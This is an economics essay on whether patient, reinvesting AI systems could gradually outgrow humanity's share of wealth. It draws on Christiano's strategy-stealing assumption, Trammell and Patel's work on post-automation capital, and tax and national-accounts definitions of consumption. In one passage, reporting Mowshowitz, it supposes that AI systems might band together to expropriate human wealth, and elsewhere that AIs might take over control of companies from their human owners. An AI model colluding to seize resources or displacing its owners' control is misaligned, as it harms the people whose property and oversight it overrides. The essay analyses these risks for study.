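# When human goals need growing resources: consumption, reinvestment and humanity's share of wealth beside patient AI

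## How spending can cost a group its share of wealth

People can consume what they own or reinvest it. Consumption, such as a dinner, a holiday or the fuel that heats a house, uses up resources for their own sake, so they can no longer help produce more. Reinvestment uses the returns on wealth to acquire or create more productive wealth. If everyone earns the same return, a group that consumes a larger fraction of its wealth each year than others do will own a shrinking share of the total, even if its own wealth is still growing.

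Some writers on artificial intelligence worry that spending could cost humans their share of wealth, because future AI systems might control wealth and want to consume almost nothing. A patient AI is one that owns or controls wealth and spends little or nothing now in order to control more later. The human share of wealth is the fraction of all productive resources that humans control, as opposed to AI systems acting for their own ends. If patient AIs hold a small part of the world's productive resources and reinvest every return, while people keep spending on food, travel and heating, the human share falls year after year, even if nobody breaks a law.

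*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal route to AI ownership through "A-corps", corporations that AI systems would run. Successful A-corps would accumulate resources, and the paper addresses the objection that they would speed humanity's gradual loss of power. Part of its answer is that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a dual economy in which humans and AI systems both accumulate capital and everyone respects property rights. They expect the human share to vanish gradually. In their accounts, an autonomous AI owner is indistinguishable from a foreign one, because the income from either goes outside the population whose welfare is in question.

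### The strategy-stealing assumption

The worry is that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), gave the assumption its name. As Christiano (2019) states it in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can do something analogous and gain about as much. "Stealing" here means copying, and the influence is flexible, meaning that its holder can later use it for any purpose. If the assumption holds, humans who start with 99% of the world's resources can expect to keep roughly 99% of the influence, however clever the holders of the other 1% are.

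In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only at the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. Carlsmith also explains how humans could keep competing after their labour has lost its value. Workers can serve someone else's values, as when a parent hires a guard to protect a child, so people might own AI systems that compete on their behalf. He doubts that this settles the matter, because even with perfectly obedient AI, a person's values can be a handicap, for example if they include protecting frail biological humans.

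Wanting to consume is a handicap of the same kind. People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future, and Christiano lists this eleventh among the ways the assumption could fail, under the heading "Other preferences". In his example, AI holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the future, while humans hold 99% and spend a tenth of theirs that way. Humans therefore spend 9.9% of the world's resources on influence and AI spends 1%, which gives AI about 9% of the influence. Christiano rounds this to 10%.

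Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. As an approximation, he treats only the part of human preferences that concerns the long term as the AI's competitor. That part starts with a tenth of what humans own, but this wealth is then invested just as the AI's is, so AI's share stays at 9%. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai called this "too glib". If people would wish, on reflection, that they had put far more weight on the long term, even a single loss of this size could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

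That exchange is about how bad one loss would be. There will be only one as long as the tenth stays set aside. If the next generation opens the fund and spends nine-tenths of it on itself, AI's share grows again, and the generation after that can repeat the mistake.

### A loss that repeats

The repeating case has simple arithmetic. Let H be human wealth and A the wealth of patient AI, both earning a return r each year. Humans use up a fraction c of their wealth each year and the AI uses up none, so human wealth grows at the rate r − c and AI wealth at r. Divide one by the other and the return cancels:

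H/A = (H₀/A₀) · e^(−ct)

H₀ and A₀ are the starting amounts, t is the number of years and e is about 2.718. The human share is H/(H + A). In an illustrative example, not a forecast, humans start with 99% of the wealth and AI with 1%, and humans use up 2% of their wealth a year.

| Years from the start | Human share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 50 | 97% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 200 | 64% |
| 230 | 50% |
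| 300 | 20% |
| 400 | 3% |

For the first half-century, the human share of wealth seems hardly to change. After about 115 years AI holds 9%, the share at which it stops in Christiano's example, but here it keeps growing. The human share falls fastest around the point where humans and AI hold equal shares, when humans lose about half a percentage point a year, about 25 times the initial pace. If AI starts with 10% of wealth instead of 1%, it reaches half sooner, after about 110 years.

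Because r has dropped out, faster growth makes everyone richer without changing the table, as long as c stays the same. Humans can therefore lose share even while becoming much richer. With a return of 5%, human wealth at parity is nearly a thousand times its starting level. People who want wealth for food and houses would have little to complain about, but share matters for other purposes, such as political influence, military security, or a claim on things whose supply is fixed.

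Two of the simplifications are easy to relax. If the AI uses up some resources too, replace c with the consumption gap, which is the fraction of wealth that humans use up each year minus the fraction that patient AI uses up. If the AI earns higher returns than human investors, the difference adds to the gap, so an AI that earns one percentage point more gains as much as it would if humans used up another one percent of their wealth each year.

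The result depends far more on the assumption that c is a constant fraction of wealth. Suppose instead that people consume a fixed amount each year, equal to 2% of their original wealth, while their capital earns 5%. Their spending soon becomes trivial relative to their wealth, so the loss is again a one-time loss and the human share settles just above 98%. The share keeps falling for centuries only if people's spending keeps pace with their wealth, and whether it would cannot be determined from the formula.

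### Why patient owners have not taken over already

If patient saving so reliably increases a group's share of wealth, the descendants of medieval savers should already own most of the world. Christiano (2014) addressed this puzzle in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, five years before he wrote about strategy-stealing. He begins with a model that he calls naive and "empirically untenable", in which resources at one time produce the resources of the next, and whoever controls the first controls the second. He then suggests that, because people and organisations are mixtures of conflicting values, we should track which values control which resources. A value controls a resource if someone is using the resource to serve that value. Values here include a person's self-interest as well as moral theories.

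Those who care mostly about the future have reason to invest, while those with other values have reason to spend now. The spenders' share of resources gradually falls until those with extremely patient values hold the great majority. The distribution then stops changing. Someone who came into 1% of the world's resources and invested it would hold 1% for a very long time.

The model favours groups that save, whether they are human or AI. A human charity saving for the distant future would gain share relative to an AI that squandered its income. Christiano brings in AI later, when he asks why reality looks so different from the model and whether that will continue.

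He answers that the most important resources in the world are people, and nobody can own the next generation of them. Parents and teachers shape their successors' values only loosely, so there is no guarantee that a creed held by 1% of this generation will be held by 1% of the next. Machine intelligences could be different, because their owners or predecessors will "probably, eventually" be able to set their values directly.

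Wages have also limited how much capital owners earn. In Christiano's round figures, the owner of 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to workers. Once machines do the work, that owner also owns about 1% of the machines doing it, and so collects about 1% of output.

When owners die, they also have to leave their fortunes to managers who never quite share their aims, so every handover moves the money a little further from its original purpose. This is value drift, the change over time in the goals that wealth serves as its controllers change or others replace them. A machine built to share its predecessor's values exactly, or one that carries on indefinitely, would avoid this loss.

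Governments also affect shares of wealth by taxing large fortunes and sometimes confiscating them. Christiano thinks machine intelligences could argue as persuasively as humans and appear as sympathetic. He thinks there is a good chance that they would therefore win representation in at least some states, and that redistribution would then not particularly tend to work against their values.

Some of these reversals are more certain than others. The one about wages follows almost directly from full automation. The one about politics is a guess about how states will treat a new kind of claimant, and a human majority that still controlled the tax system could stop the decline in its share of wealth whenever it chose. The claims about stable values depend on being able to set an AI's goals and keep them fixed. Failure would hurt patient AI too, because a system whose goals drift over 230 years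 may well come to value consumption. Christiano calls the overall picture plausible though "very far from certain". He adds that influence might pass largely to machines with alien values during the shift to machine intelligence, without any single catastrophe.

### After full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion by studying inequality. They argued that the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Piketty had claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit across generations because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel reply that capital and labour have so far needed each other. A workshop with more hammers than workers gains little from another hammer. Similarly, as the rich accumulated capital,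 its return fell and wages rose, which counteracted the growth in inequality.

Full automation removes the correction. When robots can use the hammers, additional capital stays useful however much of it there is, and capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in developed countries, rises towards 100%. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at some very high level, which is the formula above with a gap of zero. But if some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, their incomes pull away from everyone else's indefinitely. Nearly everything ends up with those among the richest at the transition, or their heirs, who save most and invest for the longest run.

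Trammell and Patel also expect returns many times higher than 5% in such an economy. This brings the crossing forward if people think of their spending as a share of their income rather than their wealth. At a return of 30%, a population that consumes a fifth of its returns has a c of 6%, and the crossing that took 230 years in the table takes about 77. They also note that it may be much easier to get an AI than a human to commit to a policy, and commitment to saving is one of the traits they think will decide who inherits.

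Economic theory has a long-standing version of this result, in which the most patient agents end up owning all the capital, but there are exceptions. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy that new people keep entering with no wealth. They prove that it can settle into a steady state where only the most patient own capital, or one where less patient people also own some. This exception matters, but newcomers who start with nothing need income to live on, and it is unclear how much the exception would help in a world where wages have collapsed.

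Trammell and Patel write about rich and poor humans. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises ("This is basic math") but disputes the premises, especially the unstated one that humans will continue to own most of the capital. He argues that if the law lets AI systems own capital, they will end up with all of it, even if everyone respects human property. He also doubts that everyone would, because AI systems might band together and expropriate humans' wealth if humans lost it too slowly. Gradual loss through spending is therefore the milder outcome, and it requires property rights to survive for centuries. If they don't, the size of c hardly matters.

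### What counts as spending

As one remedy, Trammell and Patel consider a legal minimum on spending, like the rule that American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year. It would stop heavy savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. They add in a footnote that some people might meet the rule by "spending" on things closer to investment, such as research and development. Mowshowitz asks what spending and consumption would mean at that scale. He suspects that much of what the very rich do with their money takes the form of investment but is really consumption.

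The same uncertainty affects the arithmetic of human decline, because the formula treats c, what humans spend, as a pure loss that improves AI's relative position by the same amount. That is true of a banquet but not of a settlement on another world that goes on to build its own factories, even if the founders paid for both out of the same 2%. Settling space is an expansive end, a goal that requires acquiring or creating more resources and that no ordinary level of wealth fully meets. Large-scale giving, building lasting institutions and providing for descendants may be others. The slide over centuries requires human spending to keep pace with human wealth, and expansive ends are the most likely reason it would, but they are also the spending most likely to leave productive resources behind. The share of an outlay that stays with the spender, its retained share, will differ from one goal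 to another, so how much of c humans really lose depends on which goals they pursue and on whether only some people hold expansive ones while the rest consume.

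## How economists separate consumption from investment

Economists have no single test for whether spending uses resources up or adds to them. Tax scholars want to divide the cost of government fairly, and statisticians want to measure what a country produces in a year, so they draw the line in different places. Neither group was asking who will control the world's resources in 300 years. Brooks (2017), in *The Definitions of Income*, compared 12 definitions of income that the US federal government uses and traced the differences to the policy goals of the people using them. He concluded that a pure definition of income is impossible.

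### Gifts and the definition of income

Haig–Simons income is a person's consumption plus the change in their net wealth over a period. Someone who spends $45,000 and adds $5,000 to their savings has an income of $50,000. The definition is named after Robert Haig, who in 1921 described income as a gain in a person's economic power, and Henry Simons, a University of Chicago economist who put it in its standard form in 1938. Shaviro (2025), in *The Rise, Fall, and Survival of the Haig-Simon Income Definition*, quotes Simons's formula, which measures consumption as "the market value of rights exercised in consumption". For decades most American tax experts judged every tax rule by this definition. They no longer do, but Shaviro thinks it is still useful, for example for measuring how heavily taxes fall on people whose fortunes grow much faster than their reported income.

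Simons described consumption in two ways that have different implications for gifts. Dodge quotes him on the "destruction of economic goods" in *The Fair Income Tax*. Griffith (1989) quotes a broader phrase, "the exercise of control over the use of society's scarce resources", in *Theories of Personal Deductions in the Income Tax*. A woman who gives her nephew $1,000 exercises control over the money but destroys nothing, and the nephew can still invest it.

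Simons would not have let her deduct the gift, because she gave it voluntarily and he classed it with her other personal spending. He would also have taxed the nephew, because the money made him better off, and he saw no harm in counting it twice. Part of his reason was practical, since taxing all gifts would spare courts from working out what the giver had in mind. They have to do this because American law has left gifts out of the recipient's income since 1913. *Gifts, Gafts, and Gefts* (Kahn and Kahn, 2003) describes a 1960 case in which a businessman received a Cadillac from an associate as thanks for the names of potential clients. The Supreme Court asked whether the car came from "detached and disinterested generosity", and let stand a ruling that it was taxable income.

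Few people have taken up his proposal. Kahn and Kahn defend the existing exclusion, arguing that paying tax on income entitles a person to use it for their own consumption or let someone else consume with it. Schmalbeck (2010), in *Gifts and the Income Tax*, points out that a tax system can tax the giver, the recipient, both or neither, and that the best choice is not obvious. He found no record of why Congress chose as it did in 1913.

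William Andrews, a Harvard law professor, argued in 1972 that charitable donations are not consumption by the donor. His ideal tax would fall on the real goods and services that people consume or accumulate. Griffith reports that Andrews counted a household's use of goods as consumption only if it "precludes their direct enjoyment by others". Eating a meal qualifies, because nobody else can then eat it. A donor's satisfaction doesn't stop the beneficiaries from enjoying the money, so Andrews would let the donor deduct the donation. He compared a doctor who works every Friday at a free clinic for homeless people with a tax lawyer who has no skills the poor can use, so works Fridays at the office and donates the fees. If it is right not to tax the doctor on the value of the free treatment, Andrews saw no reason to tax the lawyer on the donated fees.

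Griffith finds the comparison appealing but thinks the principle would exempt too much from tax. Suppose a doctor treats the manager of a cable television station and gets a year of free films in return. The doctor's viewing deprives nobody and costs the company nothing, yet few people would say it should go untaxed.

This is a good objection to Andrews's tax. It matters less if the question is what happened to the resources, because watching the films used nothing up. But Andrews's test gives wrong answers to that question as well. A thousand people can enjoy a donor-funded opera without excluding one another, but the performance still uses up the singers' labour. Andrews also exempted medical care, because a large medical bill usually indicates illness rather than a high standard of living. That may be a fair way to share out taxes, but medical care still consumes real resources, as Andrews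 agreed, including the surgeon's time.

Simons's approach errs in the other direction when we add people's incomes together. If the aunt earned the $1,000 this year and her nephew saves it, their combined income under his approach is $2,000, half of it consumption, although the economy produced only $1,000 and nobody has consumed any of it. Dodge argues that consumption in Simons's formula is a rule about which reductions in wealth a taxpayer may not subtract, and that the rule is incomplete because people do not consume gifts yet may not deduct them. On this view, calling a gift the donor's consumption means only that she may not deduct it, and the resources may be just as productive in someone else's hands.

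### What counts as capital in the national accounts

Government statisticians follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations describes in *The System of National Accounts (SNA)* as the internationally agreed standard for measuring economic activity. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the current edition, the 2025 SNA, in March 2025, according to ESRI, a research institute of Japan's Cabinet Office. In June, the UN Economic and Social Council passed a resolution on it, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote. The new edition keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition, according to the United Nations.

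In these accounts, saving is the part of disposable income that people do not spend on consumption goods and services. Investment is called capital formation, and most of it consists of fixed assets. A draft chapter of the new standard, the United Nations' *Capital account*, defines these as produced assets that producers use repeatedly or continuously in production for more than a year. Coal does not qualify, even though it keeps indefinitely, because a power station can burn it only once. A space probe that built copies of itself clearly would. A family's new house counts as capital because the accounts treat owner-occupiers as producers of their own housing, while its new car counts as consumption, though both last for years. Gold and paintings also count as capital formation, under the heading of valuables, even though people hold them to store value and not to produce anything.

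Successive editions of the System of National Accounts have reclassified several kinds of spending as investment. The 1993 edition did this for software, mineral exploration, artistic originals and some military spending (van de Ven 2022). The 2008 edition added research and development. Until then, statisticians had treated a firm's research as a running cost, like its electricity bill, and a government's research as part of public consumption, even though research was already adding to future output. They now count research as investment unless it clearly brings its owner no economic benefit. The 2025 edition also counts data that producers use for more than a year as a fixed asset (Singh 2025). These revisions would have lowered any estimate of c, the fraction of their wealth that humans spend each year, based on official figures, even though nobody had changed their behaviour.

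One change in 2025, by contrast, lowers measured income. A country that pumps oil runs down its reserves, and the 2008 edition did not subtract that loss from income, so it counted some sales of wealth as income. Singh explains that the new edition records the loss as a cost of production, like wear on machinery.

Education has stayed on the consumption side. The economist Theodore Schultz objected in *Investment in Human Capital* (1961), arguing that much of what economists call consumption is investment in people's abilities. He included spending on schooling and health, the cost of moving to find better work, and the wages that students give up while they study. He thought that although some spending only satisfies wants and some only raises productive capacity, most spending of this sort does both, which makes the investment hard to measure from its cost. He suggested measuring it instead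 by how much it raises people's later earnings.

Statisticians accept that schooling raises output, but a skill fits badly on a balance sheet because it cannot pass from the person who has it to another owner. A draft chapter of the new United Nations standard lists human capital among the stocks that support future well-being, but statisticians measure it in supplementary accounts. Britain's Office for National Statistics has estimated the country's stock of human capital for more than ten years, and *Measuring Human Capital in the UK Economic Accounts* (Dunn, 2022) adds an experimental account of the flows that change it.

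Schultz's argument depends on earnings, so full automation could undermine it. If machines do nearly all paid work, a degree adds little to its holder's earnings, and an engineering course becomes more like consumption, as a wine-tasting course is for most people today. Schooling would keep some value as investment if educated people were better at owning and governing the machines.

Statisticians treat donations differently than Simons did. When a household gives to a charity that provides free services, they record a transfer, not consumption by the household. Because the services have no market price, statisticians value them at what the charity spends to provide them, including wages and rent, and record that amount as the charity's own final consumption. Only the charity's spending on buildings, equipment or research counts as capital formation. A charity that trains nurses and one that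 puts on puppet shows can therefore have identical accounts, and grants to either would help a foundation meet a legal spending requirement.

### The retained share

Calculating the human share requires a number for each outlay, not just the label "consumption" or "investment". The retained share, θ (theta), is the present value of the future resources that an outlay leaves under the control of the person or group whose share is being calculated, divided by the outlay. Present value is what those future resources are worth today, given that money invested now would grow in the meantime. A meal has a θ of 0. An investment that earns the going return has a θ of 1, because it leaves its owner as well off as ordinary saving would. An invention worth twice its cost after discounting has a θ of 2. An outlay has a negative θ if it leaves behind a net liability, such as a reactor that someone must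 dismantle.

Of the fraction c that humans spend each year, they lose only the part that does not come back:

annual loss = c(1 − θ)

Here θ is the average over all the outlays, weighted by their size. This loss takes the place of c in the earlier formula.

Suppose the population in the earlier example divides its 2% a year as follows. The retained shares are invented to show the method.

| Outlay | Spending (% of wealth a year) | θ | Retained | Lost |
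|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Research | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A settlement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The loss is 1.1% a year instead of 2%, so AI reaches half of all wealth after about 418 years. Relying on the labels "consumption" and "investment" would give a worse estimate. Someone who called the whole budget consumption would expect parity after 230 years, while someone who called the research and the settlement investment, and assumed investment loses nothing, would expect it after about 919.

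The result depends heavily on the θ assumed for research. If it were 0.4, the loss would be 1.5% a year and parity would come after about 306 years. Retained shares between 0 and 1 can slow the decline but not stop it, because no item returns enough to offset the money spent on meals. To hold the human share steady with the rest of this budget unchanged, research would need a θ of 1.9, which means returning nearly twice its cost after discounting.

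A settlement that goes on to build its own factories can still have a θ of only 0.2 because the factories come late. At a return of 5%, money invested for a century grows about 148-fold, so a settlement worth thirty times its founding cost by then has a θ of about 0.2. If returns rise as far as Trammell and Patel expect after full automation, the same settlement has a θ close to zero. The rate of return cancelled out of the original formula, but it still affects the result through θ, and faster growth makes slow projects a more expensive way to keep a share of the world's wealth.

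How much people enjoy an outlay has no effect on θ. Simons faced a related puzzle about how to measure the income of an officer who attends a prince, lives at the palace, and is taken to the opera and hunting at the prince's expense, but detests both. Shaviro recounts that Simons called the problem "clearly hopeless" and kept using market values. To measure the human share of wealth, we only need to know what remains after the outlay. People may delight in the research they pay for, but their delight doesn't reduce that share.

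### Saving that leaks away

The opposite error is to assume that people keep everything the accounts record as saving. Suppose wealth earns 5% a year, and humans spend 2% on the budget above and put the other 3% into new ventures. Statisticians record all of that 3% as investment, but some ventures fail and others earn less than the AI's investments, so their average θ is 0.8. Humans then lose a further 0.6% a year, which raises the total loss to 1.7%. Parity comes after about 270 years, which cancels most of the delay from the research and the settlement.

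People can also lose control of assets they still own. The *Capital account* draft distinguishes the legal owner of an asset, whom the law entitles to its benefits, from the economic owner, who claims the benefits of using it and accepts the risks. Someone can be both and still have no say in how the asset is used. For example, if AI managers ran a company so independently that its human shareholders could no longer replace them, the managers would choose what to build and how much to pay out in dividends, but the national accounts would still count the company as the shareholders' wealth.

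Losing resources to an AI is much worse for the human share than wasting them. If humans hold 99 units of wealth and AI holds 1, and humans waste a unit, they have 98 of the remaining 99, or just under 99%. If the unit goes to the AI instead, humans have 98 of 100, and the AI's share doubles from 1% to 2%. The expression c(1 − θ) assumes that whatever humans fail to retain disappears, so it understates the decline in their share when a patient AI gains part of what they lose. The error is largest at the start, while AI owns little.

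### Whose account to keep

The retained share of an outlay depends on whose wealth we are measuring. The retained share of the aunt's $1,000 is different for the aunt, for humanity, and for the values she wants her money to serve. The table assumes that any investment earns the going return.

| What the aunt does with $1,000 | θ for the aunt | θ for humanity | θ for her values |
|---|---|---|---|
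| Gives it to a nephew who shares her aims and invests it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives it to a nephew who has other aims and invests it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives it to a nephew who spends it on a holiday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives it to an independent AI system that shares her aims and invests it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Simons used the aunt's account, which suits a tax billed to each person. The claim that humans will lose their share of wealth to patient AI concerns humanity's account, where a gift from one person to another doesn't reduce wealth and only the recipient's use of the money matters. Christiano's model of capital accumulation uses the account of values, because it tracks which values control a resource rather than who owns it. In that account, a gift to someone with other aims is a total loss, just as if the money had been spent on a banquet. Most real recipients share only some of the giver's aims.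 If the nephew would use 40% of the money for purposes his aunt cares about, θ for her values is 0.4.

The accounts can also lead to opposite choices. An aunt who cares only about her cause would rather give to an AI system that shares it than to a nephew who doesn't. If many people reasoned this way, their gifts would reduce the human share of wealth, and none of them would regret giving.

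## Wealth pursued for its own sake

Some owners neither spend their fortunes nor give them away. The founder of a large company could take its profits and spend them on houses and parties, but may prefer to leave them in the company to grow. Economists usually explain saving as postponed spending, which fits badly if the spending never comes. An owner who wants the wealth itself would satisfy that want directly by reinvesting, as other people satisfy theirs by consuming. Such an owner's fortune would then be about as hard for a patient AI to outgrow as another patient AI's.

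### The capitalist spirit

The economist Christopher Carroll argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998) that the very rich also get satisfaction from wealth that nobody consumes, either because they like having it or because unspent wealth brings them power or status. He called this the "capitalist spirit" model, after the sociologist Max Weber's account of people who pursue wealth for its own sake. Carroll contrasted it with two standard models in which wealth is a means to somebody's consumption. In the life-cycle model, people save for their own later consumption, so they plan to run their wealth down before they die. In the dynastic model, they save for what their heirs will consume. Low spending now implies more spending later in both models.

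The accounts differ most clearly over a rich old person with no children. The life-cycle model implies that this person will spend the fortune or buy an annuity, which pays an income for life and leaves nothing behind. In the dynastic model, they have nobody to save for, but someone with the capitalist spirit would keep the fortune.

However, a growing fortune doesn't prove that its owner wants wealth for its own sake. In *Do the Rich Save Too Much?*, Reiter (2004) built Carroll's idea into a model of the whole American economy and found that it helped to explain how much the richest own. Assuming that rich people hold risky stakes in their own businesses, a few of which pay off enormously, also helped to explain it. He could not easily tell the two explanations apart with the data he had.

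Carroll (2000) set out the mathematics in the published version of his paper. A person has lifetime resources W and divides them between consumption c and wealth w, which they still hold at the end. In a slightly simplified version, they choose the split that maximises

−1/c + ln w

The first term rises towards zero as consumption grows but never passes it, so consumption can add only so much satisfaction. The second term, the natural logarithm of wealth, rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. At the best split, one more unit must be worth the same in either use. An extra unit of consumption adds 1/c² and an extra unit of wealth adds 1/w, so c² = w, or

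c = √w

| Lifetime resources W | Consumption c | Wealth kept w | Share consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Doubling consumption cuts the value of another unit of consumption to a quarter, while doubling wealth only halves the value of another unit of wealth, so richer people put a growing share of their resources into wealth. Economists call anything with this property a luxury. Carroll's own version adds a constant to w, so people below a certain level of resources save nothing. They behave like the savers in the life-cycle model, and only richer people show the capitalist spirit.

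In this model, even a modest liking for ownership is enough to keep people accumulating wealth, as long as it fades more slowly than their liking for consumption. Carroll gives the example of Bill Gates, whose fortune the press then put at $40 billion. At a return of 10%, Gates would have had to spend more than $10 million a day on things that don't last just to stop getting richer. Many extravagant purchases, such as art, estates and sports teams, would not have helped, because they are assets.

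### Enjoying wealth without using it up

Carroll's owner enjoys holding a fortune, which, unlike a meal, isn't used up by being enjoyed. The owner can therefore enjoy wealth while accumulating it. If the fortune earns the going return, the only loss is consumption, c.

That loss becomes less important as the fortune grows. Suppose, for example, that an owner starts with resources of 110 and faces Carroll's choice afresh every 30 years, and that wealth grows by about 4.7% a year, which quadruples it between choices. A successor with the same tastes could take over at any point. The owner consumes 9% of the fortune in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and 1.3% in the fourth, and the fraction keeps roughly halving. Continued forever, this consumption leaves the fortune about 18% smaller than if the owner had consumed nothing, and more than nine-tenths of that reduction comes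 in the first 120 years. If all humans behaved like this and started with 99% of the world's wealth, their share would settle at about 98.8%, although their consumption would roughly double every 30 years.

The centuries-long decline described in the first section would therefore not happen here, because this owner's consumption rises only with the square root of wealth. Trammell and Patel treat taxes on capital and taxes on consumption as roughly equivalent because every dollar invested "will eventually be consumed", but that may not be true for someone who values wealth for its own sake.

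Owners' wealth can still grow more slowly than AI's because of the assets they choose. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Trammell notes that people often give up some return to own sports teams, racehorses, newspapers or famous hotels. If a tenth of human wealth were in such trophies and earned two percentage points less than AI's investments, the consumption gap would be 0.2 points a year wider. This difference is a tenth of the gap in the first section's example, and on its own it would take about 2,300 years to bring AI to half of all wealth. But it would not shrink as fortunes grew unless owners put a smaller fraction into trophies.

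### Do such owners eventually spend?

Patel raised the question on his podcast in June 2026 with his guests Trammell and Alex Imas. Imas is an economist at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Patel pointed to Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. As controlling shareholder, Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and then spend them, but he would rather it built more data centres. Patel also mentioned Elon Musk, by far the richest person in the world, who talks about building machines on the moon to launch cargo into space.

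Trammell thought such people save more because they don't satiate in the things capital provides, perhaps because they want to explore the universe. Satiation is the point at which more of something adds little or nothing to how well a person's wants are met. He rejected the explanation that they save because they care little for what other humans can do for them. He imagined one person who prefers a human therapist and another who is happy with an AI. If both satiate equally quickly in the things capital provides, they have about the same reason to save.

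A formula in Trammell's Forethought essay shows why. It gives a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods as 10(1 − e^(−K)), which can never exceed 10. Satisfaction from human services is a separate term, so it does not affect the value of another unit of machine-made goods. As K rises from 1 to 10, that value falls about 8,100-fold. If a unit saved today becomes ten units by the time K reaches 10, those ten will be worth about 1/800 as much as the one is worth now, so this person should spend. If satisfaction were ln K instead, the value of another unit would fall only tenfold, and the ten units would be worth exactly as much as the one. If satisfaction rose in proportion to K, they would be worth ten times as much, and the person should wait.

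Patel's examples don't establish whether Zuckerberg wants wealth for its own sake. He may be postponing his spending, and selling shares could weaken his control of Meta. Imas doubted that many people want accumulation for itself. He said magnates have historically built libraries because getting rich is part of a social life in which they want others to admire them. Patel replied that they gave the money away because they were going to die. Imas accepted that Patel would be "totally right" about anyone who simply wanted to accumulate, but said preferences don't usually work like that.

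Imas also expected falling returns to push the rich to consume more. If people tire of what capital produces, further investment earns less, and owners have less reason to put off spending. Patel could not see how returns would fall in an explosively growing economy. Trammell answered that they could, depending on how one measures them. One robot might build a hundred more in a year, but the number of ballerinas would stay the same. If the price of a robot, measured in ballet tickets, fell a hundredfold, an investor who waited a year could buy no more tickets than before.

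That would discourage someone saving for the ballet, but not someone who wanted robots. Carroll's owner would not respond either. If wealth grows by a factor R before the owner enjoys it, the second term becomes ln(Rw), which equals ln R + ln w. No choice of c changes ln R, so the best split is still c = √w, whatever the return. Lower returns would make the owner consume more only if their taste for wealth faded more slowly than a logarithm. Carroll finds that tax also has a limited effect. In his version, raising the tax on bequests from 40% to 80% makes people consume more, but the share they keep still approaches 100% as they get richer.

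To Imas's point about libraries, Trammell replied that people who always want more capital exist today and existed in the past, but they have not taken over the economy because heirs squandered their fortunes or foundations spent them. Patel added that, before index funds, heirs who tried to preserve a fortune struggled even to match the growth of the economy. In their joint essay, Trammell and Patel predict that after full automation such spending will be the only limit on how large a family fortune can become. Family trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly could weaken that limit, as could much longer lives.

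The dissipation of fortunes also shows that the wish to accumulate has seldom outlived the person who had it. A fortune does little for humanity's share of wealth in 200 years if its third owner prefers to spend it. Imas had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions might be enough to sustain that share. Whether they would be depends on how strongly growth favours the people who save most.

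### Wealth as influence

Trammell told Patel that people can also accumulate wealth as a means to other ends. Besides utilitarian giving, he mentioned political, philosophical and religious influence, which can lead people into an arms race over what society looks like and what others believe. Carroll argues that people who save for power, out of pride in making money, or to endow a university behave almost exactly like people who love money itself. Their effects on humanity's share of wealth can still differ, because some of them will one day use the money.

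Some influence comes from wealth that stays unspent. The railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, whom Carroll quotes, thought that giving away his surplus would mean giving up control. A large shareholder can vote on a company's plans every year without giving up any shares. Seeking influence through campaigns, advertising or missionary work, however, uses up people's time, machines and energy.

Trammell's Forethought essay describes "contest goods", whose value to one user depends on how much everyone else is using. If two billionaires each spend 1% of their wealth a year promoting opposite causes, neither gains an advantage, and both become poorer relative to a patient AI that spends nothing. Growing richer doesn't necessarily satisfy them, because the opponent is growing richer too. Not all contests escalate this way. Trammell suggests that once both sides of a lawsuit have spent enough,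 further spending might achieve almost nothing because the strength of the evidence decides the case, but in a war, whoever spends most might be almost certain to win.

A person who wants influence over the distant future would be competing with AI systems for it, so they would have reason to match those systems' saving. Few other motives fit the strategy-stealing assumption so well. Such a person would also mind if AI managers took over the decisions at a company they owned, while someone who only enjoyed ranking high on a list of the rich might not notice.

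One reason to hold wealth for its influence could be temporary. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to replace human labour and expect their wealth at that moment to determine how much AI labour they will control. They save partly to gain a larger share of that labour, and accept a lower return on productive capital in exchange. This motive disappears once the AI labour has been allocated, which is just when patient AI might begin to accumulate wealth.

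### Status when the rivals are AI systems

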